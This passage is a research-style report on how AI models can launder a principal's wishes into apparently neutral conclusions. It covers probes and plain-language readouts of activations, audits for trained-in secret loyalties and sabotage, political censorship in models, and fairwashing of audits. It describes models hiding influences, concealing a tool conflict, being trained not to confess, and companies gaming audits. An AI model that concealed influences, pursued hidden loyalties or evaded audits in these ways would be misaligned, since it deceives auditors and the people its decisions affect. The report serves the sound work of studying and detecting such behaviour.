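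To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model correctly worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever the user suggested. In the notation used earlier, the middle step depended on the wish *g* in the hard problem and on the evidence *e* in the easy one.

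A tester who only edited the text would probably miss this, because changing the written 0.8 would change the final answer. A model writing about the nurse programme could similarly choose a cost per family that leads to the conclusion that the programme should close.

Anthropic reported in March 2025 that circuit tracing captured only a fraction of the model's computation and took a few hours of human work for prompts of tens of words. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, and the trace did not explain why the model used the user's answer.

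### Reading activations in plain language

A newer method gives results that are much quicker to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the description must have captured.

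Researchers used written descriptions of a model's activations to study Claude Opus 4.6 in a test that resembles a hidden instruction. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and shifted the model's activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random shift had less effect, so the descriptions had identified something that influenced the answer. They also showed odd and even answers both under consideration, with neither chosen yet, which means that an unstated influence can be present before an answer is.

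The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain made-up details about the text the model has just read, such as quotations that aren't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. An auditor who read "the agency wants closure" in one description could treat it as a lead, but hardly as proof.

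Such tools may also miss part of the activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity to a person's, where some processing can be reported but most is automatic. If a wish acts through the automatic part, a tool that looks for content the model could put into words may not find it.

### Knowledge or a wish?

A model may have an early answer simply because the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, without planting hints. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started out much less accurate and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe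 and the monitor improved at almost the same rate on these questions.

In 215 of 522 exam responses, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with at least 90% confidence from start to finish. In one, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". It misleads readers about how hard the model found the question, but nobody had suggested an answer to the model.

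The study also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it. Probes predicted the answer at the start of the reasoning more accurately in larger models, probably because larger models know more. Early answers should therefore become more common as models improve, even if nobody slants the prompts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 used a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which it should have disclosed. Both the plain-language descriptions and a circuit trace indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Reaching an answer early and concealing a disagreement with the evidence closely resembles laundering, but this answer came from arithmetic and was correct.

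Laundering doesn't require an early answer either. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs opened mostly after the first round, so a probe applied before the first analysis might have detected the belief given in the prompt but no finished answer.

### When a probe reads only the hint

A probe may also detect the wish in the model's activations even if the wish did not affect the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate set of probes to recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning. The probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and they worked well even when the model's answer did not follow the hint.

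When they followed this signal through Qwen's reasoning on one question set, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The dip may be partly due to the probe reading only one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary single-token probes did little better than chance at predicting the answer during long reasoning, while probes that pooled information from many tokens succeeded.

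This objection applies less to the probes for motivated reasoning, because both motivated and aligned responses contain a hint and end with the hinted option. But the probes could still be detecting something that correlates with motivation, such as the model's uncertainty about the question, since a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to switch. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

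### A comparison that would separate them

To tell knowledge from a wish, a tester can combine the evidence-change and instruction-change tests and read the early answer in each combination. The tester would first train a probe on other programmes to predict the final recommendation. These are invented results for the nurse programme, giving the average probability of closure that the probe predicts before any reasoning:

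| Records in the file | Agency wants to close | No wish stated | Agency wants to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak results | 95% | 60% | 12% |
| Strong results | 93% | 15% | 6% |

When the agency states no wish, the early answer depends heavily on the records, so the model has quickly judged the evidence. Once the agency states a wish, the early answer follows it and barely depends on the records. If the early answer had followed the records in all three columns, that would have been evidence that the model knew the answer.

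The neutral prompt should contain a sentence of similar length on the same subject, such as "The agency reviews its services every year." Otherwise the probe might respond to the extra sentence rather than to the wish in it. The tester should also train the probe on some ways of expressing a wish and test it on others, because a real principal may only imply the wish.

To test causation, the last step, the tester could find the direction in the activations that separates prompts with the wish from matched neutral ones, subtract it while the model reads the prompt, and then let the model write normally. If the recommendation returned to what the neutral prompt produces, and a random change of the same size had much less effect, the wish probably caused the early answer. Ending the subtraction before the reasoning starts would avoid the main ambiguity in the experiment by Cox and colleagues.

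But a tester who has run all six combinations can already see from the final recommendations whether the wish made a difference. The labels for a motivated-reasoning probe come from the same kind of comparison, so the probe learns to imitate the instruction-change test and isn't an independent check on it. The internal evidence adds information about when and how the wish affected the answer. A probe could also screen thousands of decisions with little compute, and testers could reserve paired prompts for those it flags. It would be most valuable where nobody knows what the wish was or where to find it, but Mirtaheri and Belkin tested only multiple-choice questions with hints they had planted.

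### Who can look inside

Most people affected by an AI review could not do any of this. An agency that uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only the model's text, not its activations, so even the director could not run a probe on the nurse review. The developer could, but it would be examining its own product, often at the request of a customer that the findings could harm.

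The activations can still be obtained if the agency used a model with public weights and kept the exact prompt and output. Running the saved text back through the same version of the model recreates them at every token, even if nobody recorded them at the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues collected theirs this way. A university could do this for an eight-billion-parameter model with modest equipment, but a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs far more.

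The saved spreadsheets for the humanities grants contain the question and ChatGPT's answers, but only OpenAI could examine the model that produced those answers. An outside expert could run the same grant descriptions through an open model and probe that instead, but the results would be weak evidence about what happened inside ChatGPT.

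## Can auditors find a goal that was trained into a model?

Suppose the health agency has no view about the nurse programme, but the company that built its AI model trained the model to favour cutting public services. Parents could remove every hint of a preferred answer from the prompt and the model would still recommend closing the programme, so the instruction-change test would not detect the company's preference. The agency might publish the review as neutral in good faith, because the principal is the company.

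### How a conclusion gets into training

Someone can slant a model by choosing the text it learns from, writing one-sided examples for its later training (*fine-tuning*), or telling the people who rate its answers which conclusions to prefer. The slant ends up in the model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would a prompt.

A model can pick up a slant that its developer didn't intend. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched an open training dataset for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated for its media. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, and the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more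 pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

Researchers call the deliberate kind a *secret loyalty*. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed orientation towards a specific actor's interests that someone intentionally gave the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This description matches Grok's searches for Musk's posts. If nobody intended those searches, as xAI says, they would not meet Forethought's definition.

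### The 2025 blind audit

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this goal. Four teams with different kinds of access then tried to find the goal without knowing what it was, and three succeeded. Asking the model directly about its goal never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations into recognisable features, could help recover it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message, because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

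It is encouraging that three out of four teams succeeded, but they tested only one model with one goal. Human teams also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents. One agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models.

### AuditBench

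*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

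The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
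| Model continues an answer begun for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the model's activations, but they need more control over its input than many chat services allow.

The agent's success rate varied widely between the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor wouldn't know which of these groups a commercial model resembled.

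One behaviour is close to the invented company's bias against public services. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Even in the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because it saw features about regulation and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. With plain-language descriptions of the activations, it succeeded in 14.

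### When the evidence doesn't help the auditor

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The agent never tried the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. This explains much of the helper's value, because the helper wrote varied inputs that the agent didn't think of.

Evidence can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them.

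The agent also had difficulty interpreting the evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for sycophancy. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about coding and puzzles.

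More capable agents may close some of this gap. But the success rates are also generous, because an auditor who accused a company of ten biases and was wrong about nine would not persuade a court. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the rates also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Adding innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two innocent models that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the five models. The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

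The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging thousands of scores hid this evidence, because even the innocent models sometimes behaved badly. The researcher found the evidence by reading the worst transcripts. Auditors could miss objectivity-laundering in the same way, because a principal may need only one slanted review, which an average would hide.

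The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was an easy test. It also provides little evidence about false accusations, because it included only two innocent models. An audit with a 75% false-positive rate would still clear both about 6% of the time.

### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a harder case by training small models to favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations and behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

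They then varied what the auditors knew. Five standard ways of questioning the models found nothing when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Once the auditors knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, and most other techniques did worse.

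Knowing who might benefit therefore seems to help more than knowing when the loyalty appears, although each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge was tried only 30 times. People who suspect laundering often have a possible beneficiary in mind. The parents, for example, can guess that the model's maker or one of its large customers might gain from the closure. Without a suspect, an auditor who tried 50 possible beneficiaries in 40 kinds of conversation, 20 times each, would need 40,000 conversations.

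Even an auditor with full information needs a comparison. Given that information, Petri found the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But its prompts were so extreme that the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. Swapping in other politicians was more informative. In one such check, the questions drew out loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

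Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data carried the loyalty, so did five of the seven conversations with the top rating. When only about 3% did, it was one of three. These numbers are tiny, but even one such conversation gives an investigator a lead. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write training data that the screening model would rate as harmless.

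Specialists disagree about how well black-box testing works. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls it inadequate and recommends that developers run both black-box and white-box tests at every stage of training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this might change. The experiments don't resolve the disagreement, because Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box methods, while in AuditBench the black-box tools did best.

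A loyalty is probably easier to find if it often affects the model's outputs. If a company uses one to slant thousands of policy reviews, auditors have many chances to notice it. A loyalty that affects one review a year would be very hard to find.

### Censored models outside the laboratory

Chinese models let auditors test for goals that no auditor planted. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require it to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that the government considers a threat to national unity or social stability. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the questions, and the other five refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo,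 the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

Training text from a censored internet could explain some of this, but if it were the main cause, asking in English should remove most of the difference. All the models refused less in English, yet the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. The gap between models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins may also explain this. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

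Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
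| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Like the test using loan applications that differed only in religion, this one works even when no prompt contains a wish. A tester could apply it to the nurse programme by keeping the records fixed and changing only whether a public agency or a private company runs the programme. The models in the US row are a useful control because they also refused more requests set in China, so some of the effect may be ordinary caution about a country where organising is risky.

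The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people *in support of* the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found to be aimed more at collective action than at criticism. An auditor who expected the models simply to protect the government would have misread them.

Counting refusals can also miss a slant. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive answers, such as directing the user to official channels, 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English. A slanted answer can also look normal. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing the prompt language. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

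The problem also appears outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when users asked in Russian about political figures. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English.

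These cases only partly fit the definition of objectivity-laundering. China's policy is public, but someone using an app built on a Chinese model may not know which model it uses. In the case of state media in training data, it is also unclear whether anyone intended to influence AI models.

### Do the laboratory methods work on real censorship?

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried auditing methods on two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose 90 questions that often produced false answers and collected more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers could include. They ran the public weights themselves, so they could tell that the censorship was in the weights and not in a provider's filter, which Liu and colleagues could not do.

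Across ten answers per question, one of the models normally revealed 26% of the censored facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. That training contained none of the censored facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

Some techniques that had worked on laboratory models did not help with censored ones. Having the model write the user's message, one of the best tools in AuditBench, made the answers less honest than normal. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in the 2025 game, gave no clear benefit. But when the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it almost as well as an uncensored one did. Its developer had presumably trained it to avoid certain subjects but not to defend its answers afterwards, whereas the laboratory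 models had been trained specifically not to confess.

The auditors of the Qwen models also knew which subjects to ask about and had true answers to compare with the models' responses. Auditors have no such answers for whether a home-visiting programme is worth its cost. A model trained to favour spending cuts could state every fact correctly and still give too much weight to the programme's bad years.

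### What a failed search can support

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the audit was to find a goal if there was one. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, and *d* the chance that the audit finds it if it exists. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, the probability that remains after it finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If *d* is 87%, about the best result in AuditBench for any tool and type of model, a clean audit lowers the probability to 1.4%. If *d* is 22%, the average for the hardest models, a clean audit lowers it only to 8%. Both values of *d* are probably too high for a real audit, because they were measured with ten guesses allowed.

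Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because they share blind spots. If 16 runs each had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But an agent that never asks about legislation will miss a bias about legislation in every run.

An auditor can estimate *d* by planting a goal in a copy of the same model and running the same audit on it, much as Treutlein and colleagues did. The estimate may still be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops throughout training. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

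A failed search supports a specific claim better than a general one. If a tester runs 300 pairs of reviews that differ only in who runs the programme, and the recommendation never changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, at 95% confidence). That is good evidence against a frequent bias towards private providers in similar reviews. It isn't evidence that the model has no hidden goals, and it doesn't rule out a bias that appears only when, say, a particular politician has criticised the programme.

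The developer can search places that an outsider can't. The forum post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that someone who deliberately inserts a loyalty leaves traces in logs, training data, code history and the differences between versions of the weights. But if the developer itself wanted the model to favour cuts, it would also control those records.

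## Can an explanation be manufactured to pass an audit?

When an auditor or a court asks how a complex model makes decisions, a company can supply a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that gives nearly the same results. The simpler model may match most of the decisions and still misstate how the company makes them. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their paper, *Fairwashing*, shows that software can produce the misleading explanations automatically.

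### How two rules can agree on 95% of cases

Two different rules give the same answer whenever the facts they use point the same way, which may be true of most cases. Suppose the health agency approves nurse visits for families with 10 points or more, but secretly refuses every family that has complained about the agency. It tells an auditor only about the points. These are invented results for 1,000 applications:

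| Families | Number | Real decision | Decision under the stated rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points or more, no complaint | 450 | Approve | Approve |
| 10 points or more, complained | 50 | Refuse | Approve |
| Under 10 points, no complaint | 450 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Under 10 points, complained | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the explanation and the real model give the same decision. Here it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The usual measure of unfairness in this research is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

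unfairness = |P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 2)|

The agency actually approves none of the 100 families that complained and half of the other 900, so the unfairness is 0.5. Under the stated rule, it would approve half of each group, and the unfairness would be zero. The secret rule changes the result for only 5% of families, so the explanation is right about the other 95% but hides all of the unfairness.

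Fairwashing requires an explanation that has low unfairness and closely matches the agency's decisions, because neither measure means much alone. A rule that refused everybody would also have an unfairness of zero, but it would match only 55% of the agency's decisions.

### Searching for the fairest-looking explanation

Aïvodji and colleagues automated this with a program called LaundryML. They used 32,561 records from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000, and 6,167 criminal records from Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. For each task they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. They then imagined that a group of people had sued over the model's decisions and demanded an explanation.

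LaundryML searches for rule lists, in which the first rule that fits a person decides the case. It looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

where the error is the share of the real model's decisions that the list gets wrong, and *K* is the number of rules. A higher β makes the search care more about looking fair, and a higher λ makes it prefer shorter lists. The researchers tried 12 combinations of β and λ for each dataset and collected 50 lists from each. They kept only the lists with at most half the real model's unfairness, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

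| Data | Unfairness of the real model | Unfairness of the explanation | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida reoffending (Black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks facts by how strongly they influence a model. On the income data, gender ranked second for the real model and last for the explanation. An auditor who ran this tool on the explanation alone would have found little reason to worry about gender.

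The Florida result is weaker than it looks because the explanation is wrong about one decision in four, and people can notice the errors in their own cases. In the nurse example, each of the 50 families refused despite having 10 points or more could show the auditor that their refusal contradicts the agency's stated rule.

Explaining one decision at a time removes that risk for the company. In this version, LaundryML fits a rule list to the tenth of the group most similar to the person who complained, and the researchers kept only lists that gave that person's actual result. They tried this for 2,634 women in the income data whom the model had rejected and whose sets of similar people showed some unfairness. With the highest β, they found an explanation with zero unfairness for all of them, so a woman who saw only her own explanation would have had no unfairness to object to.

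### New people and new models

An explanation made to satisfy one group might be expected to fail when someone tries it on another. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this with four datasets, four kinds of complex model and three kinds of simple explanation. They could always find a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of facts turned into a probability, with less than half the real model's unfairness. Its fidelity was above 92% on the income data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on the Florida data. (Halving the unfairness was a small change for the credit card models, whose approval rates differed by only two or three percentage points to begin with.)

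The explanations did about as well on people the researchers had left out of the search, so an auditor can't expose most of them by testing them on a second group and checking whether fidelity drops.

Many explanations also fitted models they were not made for. One that matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on the income data matched 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other models. This is partly to be expected, since models trained on the same data mostly agree with one another. But an auditor can't use an explanation that fits four models almost equally well to learn what is specific to any of them, even though its fidelity is high.

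Aïvodji and colleagues propose examining all the high-fidelity explanations instead of the one the company chose. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity and calculates the lowest and highest unfairness that any explanation of that type can have. The company had plenty of room to choose a flattering explanation if those with 95% fidelity range from no unfairness to a great deal, and almost none if they all look about as unfair as the real model. The range was wider for the income data than for the Florida data. The method measures the opportunity for fairwashing but can't show that a company took it.

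### Comparing the explanation's mistakes

The agency's stated rule is wrong about 50 of the 100 families that complained and none of the other 900. An honest simplification would normally have more similar error rates in the two groups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, the test calculates how often the explanation approves people whom the real model approved, and how often it approves people whom the real model refused. It then combines the differences between the groups into one number, which is zero if both rates are the same in each group. A number above a chosen threshold counts as fairwashing.

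The auditor needs only the explanation and the decisions people actually received. In one experiment with the Florida data, halving the explanation's apparent unfairness quadrupled the number.

The threshold can't be zero, because even an honest explanation of an unfair model tends to look fairer than the model. Suppose the real approval rates differ by 0.20, and in both groups the explanation approves 90% of the people the model approved and 10% of those it refused. The explanation's approval rates then differ by

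0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16

Ordinary mistakes have removed a fifth of the difference without anyone trying to hide it.

A company that knows about the test can search for an explanation that stays just below the threshold. For one Florida model with an unfairness of 0.214, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that an explanation with no unfairness could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the lowest unfairness the company could show was 0.107. The company could therefore still hide half of the unfairness, although they describe the test as robust to an informed company. A stricter threshold would let the company hide less, but it would also flag honest explanations more often.

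### A different model for the auditor

FRAUD-Detect relies on genuine decisions, but a company can answer falsely if the auditor gets decisions only by querying its system. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

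A company can change an audit's result with very few false answers. If an auditor submits 200 cases from each of two groups, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. A company that is one point over the limit can pass by changing two answers out of 400.

The company can also answer every query truthfully and replace the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness this allows if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. For two groups of equal size, even the best choice of cases leaves room for an increase of

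(N − B) / s

where *s* is the size of each group, *B* is the number of cases checked, and *N* is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 people in one group and 250 of 500 in the other. The company could approve the 200 it refused in the first group and refuse the 250 it approved in the second, so *N* is 450. If the auditor checks 100 of those cases, the gap can still grow by 350/500, from 10 percentage points to 80.

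No real company would want that model, since it would ignore almost everything about the applicants. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found less manipulation than the formula allows, though checking more cases never eliminated it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) similarly concludes that a company with a large enough model can always game a query-only audit without losing much accuracy.

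Some audits let the company choose which cases to submit. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) looked for samples that would seem both fair and representative. They measured fairness by dividing the approval rate of the group approved less often by that of the other group. Regulators often want this ratio to be at least 0.8, but in all seven datasets it started between 0.30 and 0.69. In three of them, a company could submit a tenth of its data, reach 0.8 and pass seven statistical tests that compared the sample with the full data. In the other four, it could not get past 0.54 undetected. Larger samples left less room for this kind of manipulation, and the researchers advise auditors not to let the company pick the sample freely.

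### What an auditor can know in advance

An auditor who already knows roughly what honest answers look like can notice false ones. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that both look fair and meet those expectations. A public dataset is therefore a poor check, because the company can use it to work out what the auditor expects.

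They also tested private datasets in which the auditor knew the correct answers. The auditor accused the company of manipulation if its answers contained more errors than those of the best honest models. On an easy task, judging whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero as the auditor checked more cases. On two harder tasks, the company could still hide some after the auditor had checked 5,000 cases. Honest models make more mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and the company can pass off false answers as ordinary mistakes. This would be a serious problem for nurse visits, because nobody has a list of the families who should have received a visit.

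*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) checks a company's answers to the auditor against a second source that may contain errors. On census income data, this method caught 80% of companies that changed answers at random but only 57% of those that shifted their scores.

Another approach is to hide the auditor's questions from the company. In the protocol by Godinot and colleagues, the company first records its answers to a long list of cases and can't change them later. The auditor then looks up a random part of the list with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor also includes a few *canaries*, cases whose true answers the auditor already has.

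The company now has to falsify enough answers, with a margin of safety, to pass whichever cases the auditor draws. For example, if a company is one percentage point over the limit, the auditor draws 400 cases from a list of 2,000, and there are five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the paper's formulas put the chance of catching the company at 37%, up from 2% in an ordinary audit. That probably overstates the benefit, because the formula gives enough false answers to pass 95% of the time, and fewer might do. In the paper's tests on real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but where one group made up only 8% of the cases, that chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries.

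### Proving which model made the decision

Cryptography can also tie each decision to a particular model. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from its model, and could not find a different model that matches the code. With each decision, the company supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows, without revealing the model, that the committed model produced this output from this input. If the auditor and the applicants all receive proofs for the same commitment, the company can't use one model for the audit and another for the public.

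Researchers have designed several systems like this. Godinot and colleagues describe one from 2024 that lets an auditor test a model without seeing it or its data, and one from 2025 that verifies fairness on the cases a model receives while in use. These systems need the company's cooperation and may need a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues noted in 2025 that cryptographic methods had yet to be adopted.

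Even a perfect proof would not show why the company chose that model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models on each of four standard datasets and looked for ones that reversed the decision about a particular person while staying within 1% of the best model's prediction error. They found such a model for 38% of defendants in the Florida data, 49% of applicants in a small German credit dataset and 5% of people in the census data. Further accuracy and fairness checks lowered these figures to 23%, 35% and 3%. By editing a finished model, they could reverse nearly any single decision without changing the decisions in the other cases they scored.

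Whether an auditor would notice depends on what the company has to hand over:

| What the auditor receives | Model edited by hand | Model selected from many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the ability to query the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a search plan registered beforehand | Detected | Detected |

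Companies can also prove cryptographically that a model came from a training run, which makes hand-editing harder to hide. But the proof is just as valid for a model the company picked from many it trained. The health agency could train 500 models, pick one that refuses a family it dislikes, commit to it, and issue a valid proof with every decision.

As with LLM hacking, registering a plan in advance would make it much harder to manufacture an explanation that passes an audit. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards and found no field that requires such a plan, although some researchers register one voluntarily.

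### When a language model writes the explanation

Fidelity in the fairwashing studies means how often an explanation's decisions match the model's. An auditor can count the matches for a rule list because it gives a decision for every case. That doesn't work for a letter telling a family that "your circumstances did not meet our current priorities", which gives no decision for any other family. Researchers have no agreed equivalent of fidelity for prose.

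One substitute is to show the explanation to readers and ask them to predict the system's decisions in new cases. But their accuracy then depends on what they already believe as well as on the explanation. Someone who already suspects that the agency punishes complaints might predict its decisions well after reading a letter that never mentions complaints. Another language model used as the reader has the same problem, since it may fill the gaps with its own guesses.

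Specific reasons give auditors more to check. If a letter cites the family's distance from a clinic as the reason for a denial, the auditor can look for approved families who live just as far away. Finding one such family proves little, because distance may matter only when combined with other factors. If the auditor can run the system, an evidence-change test on the distance is better.

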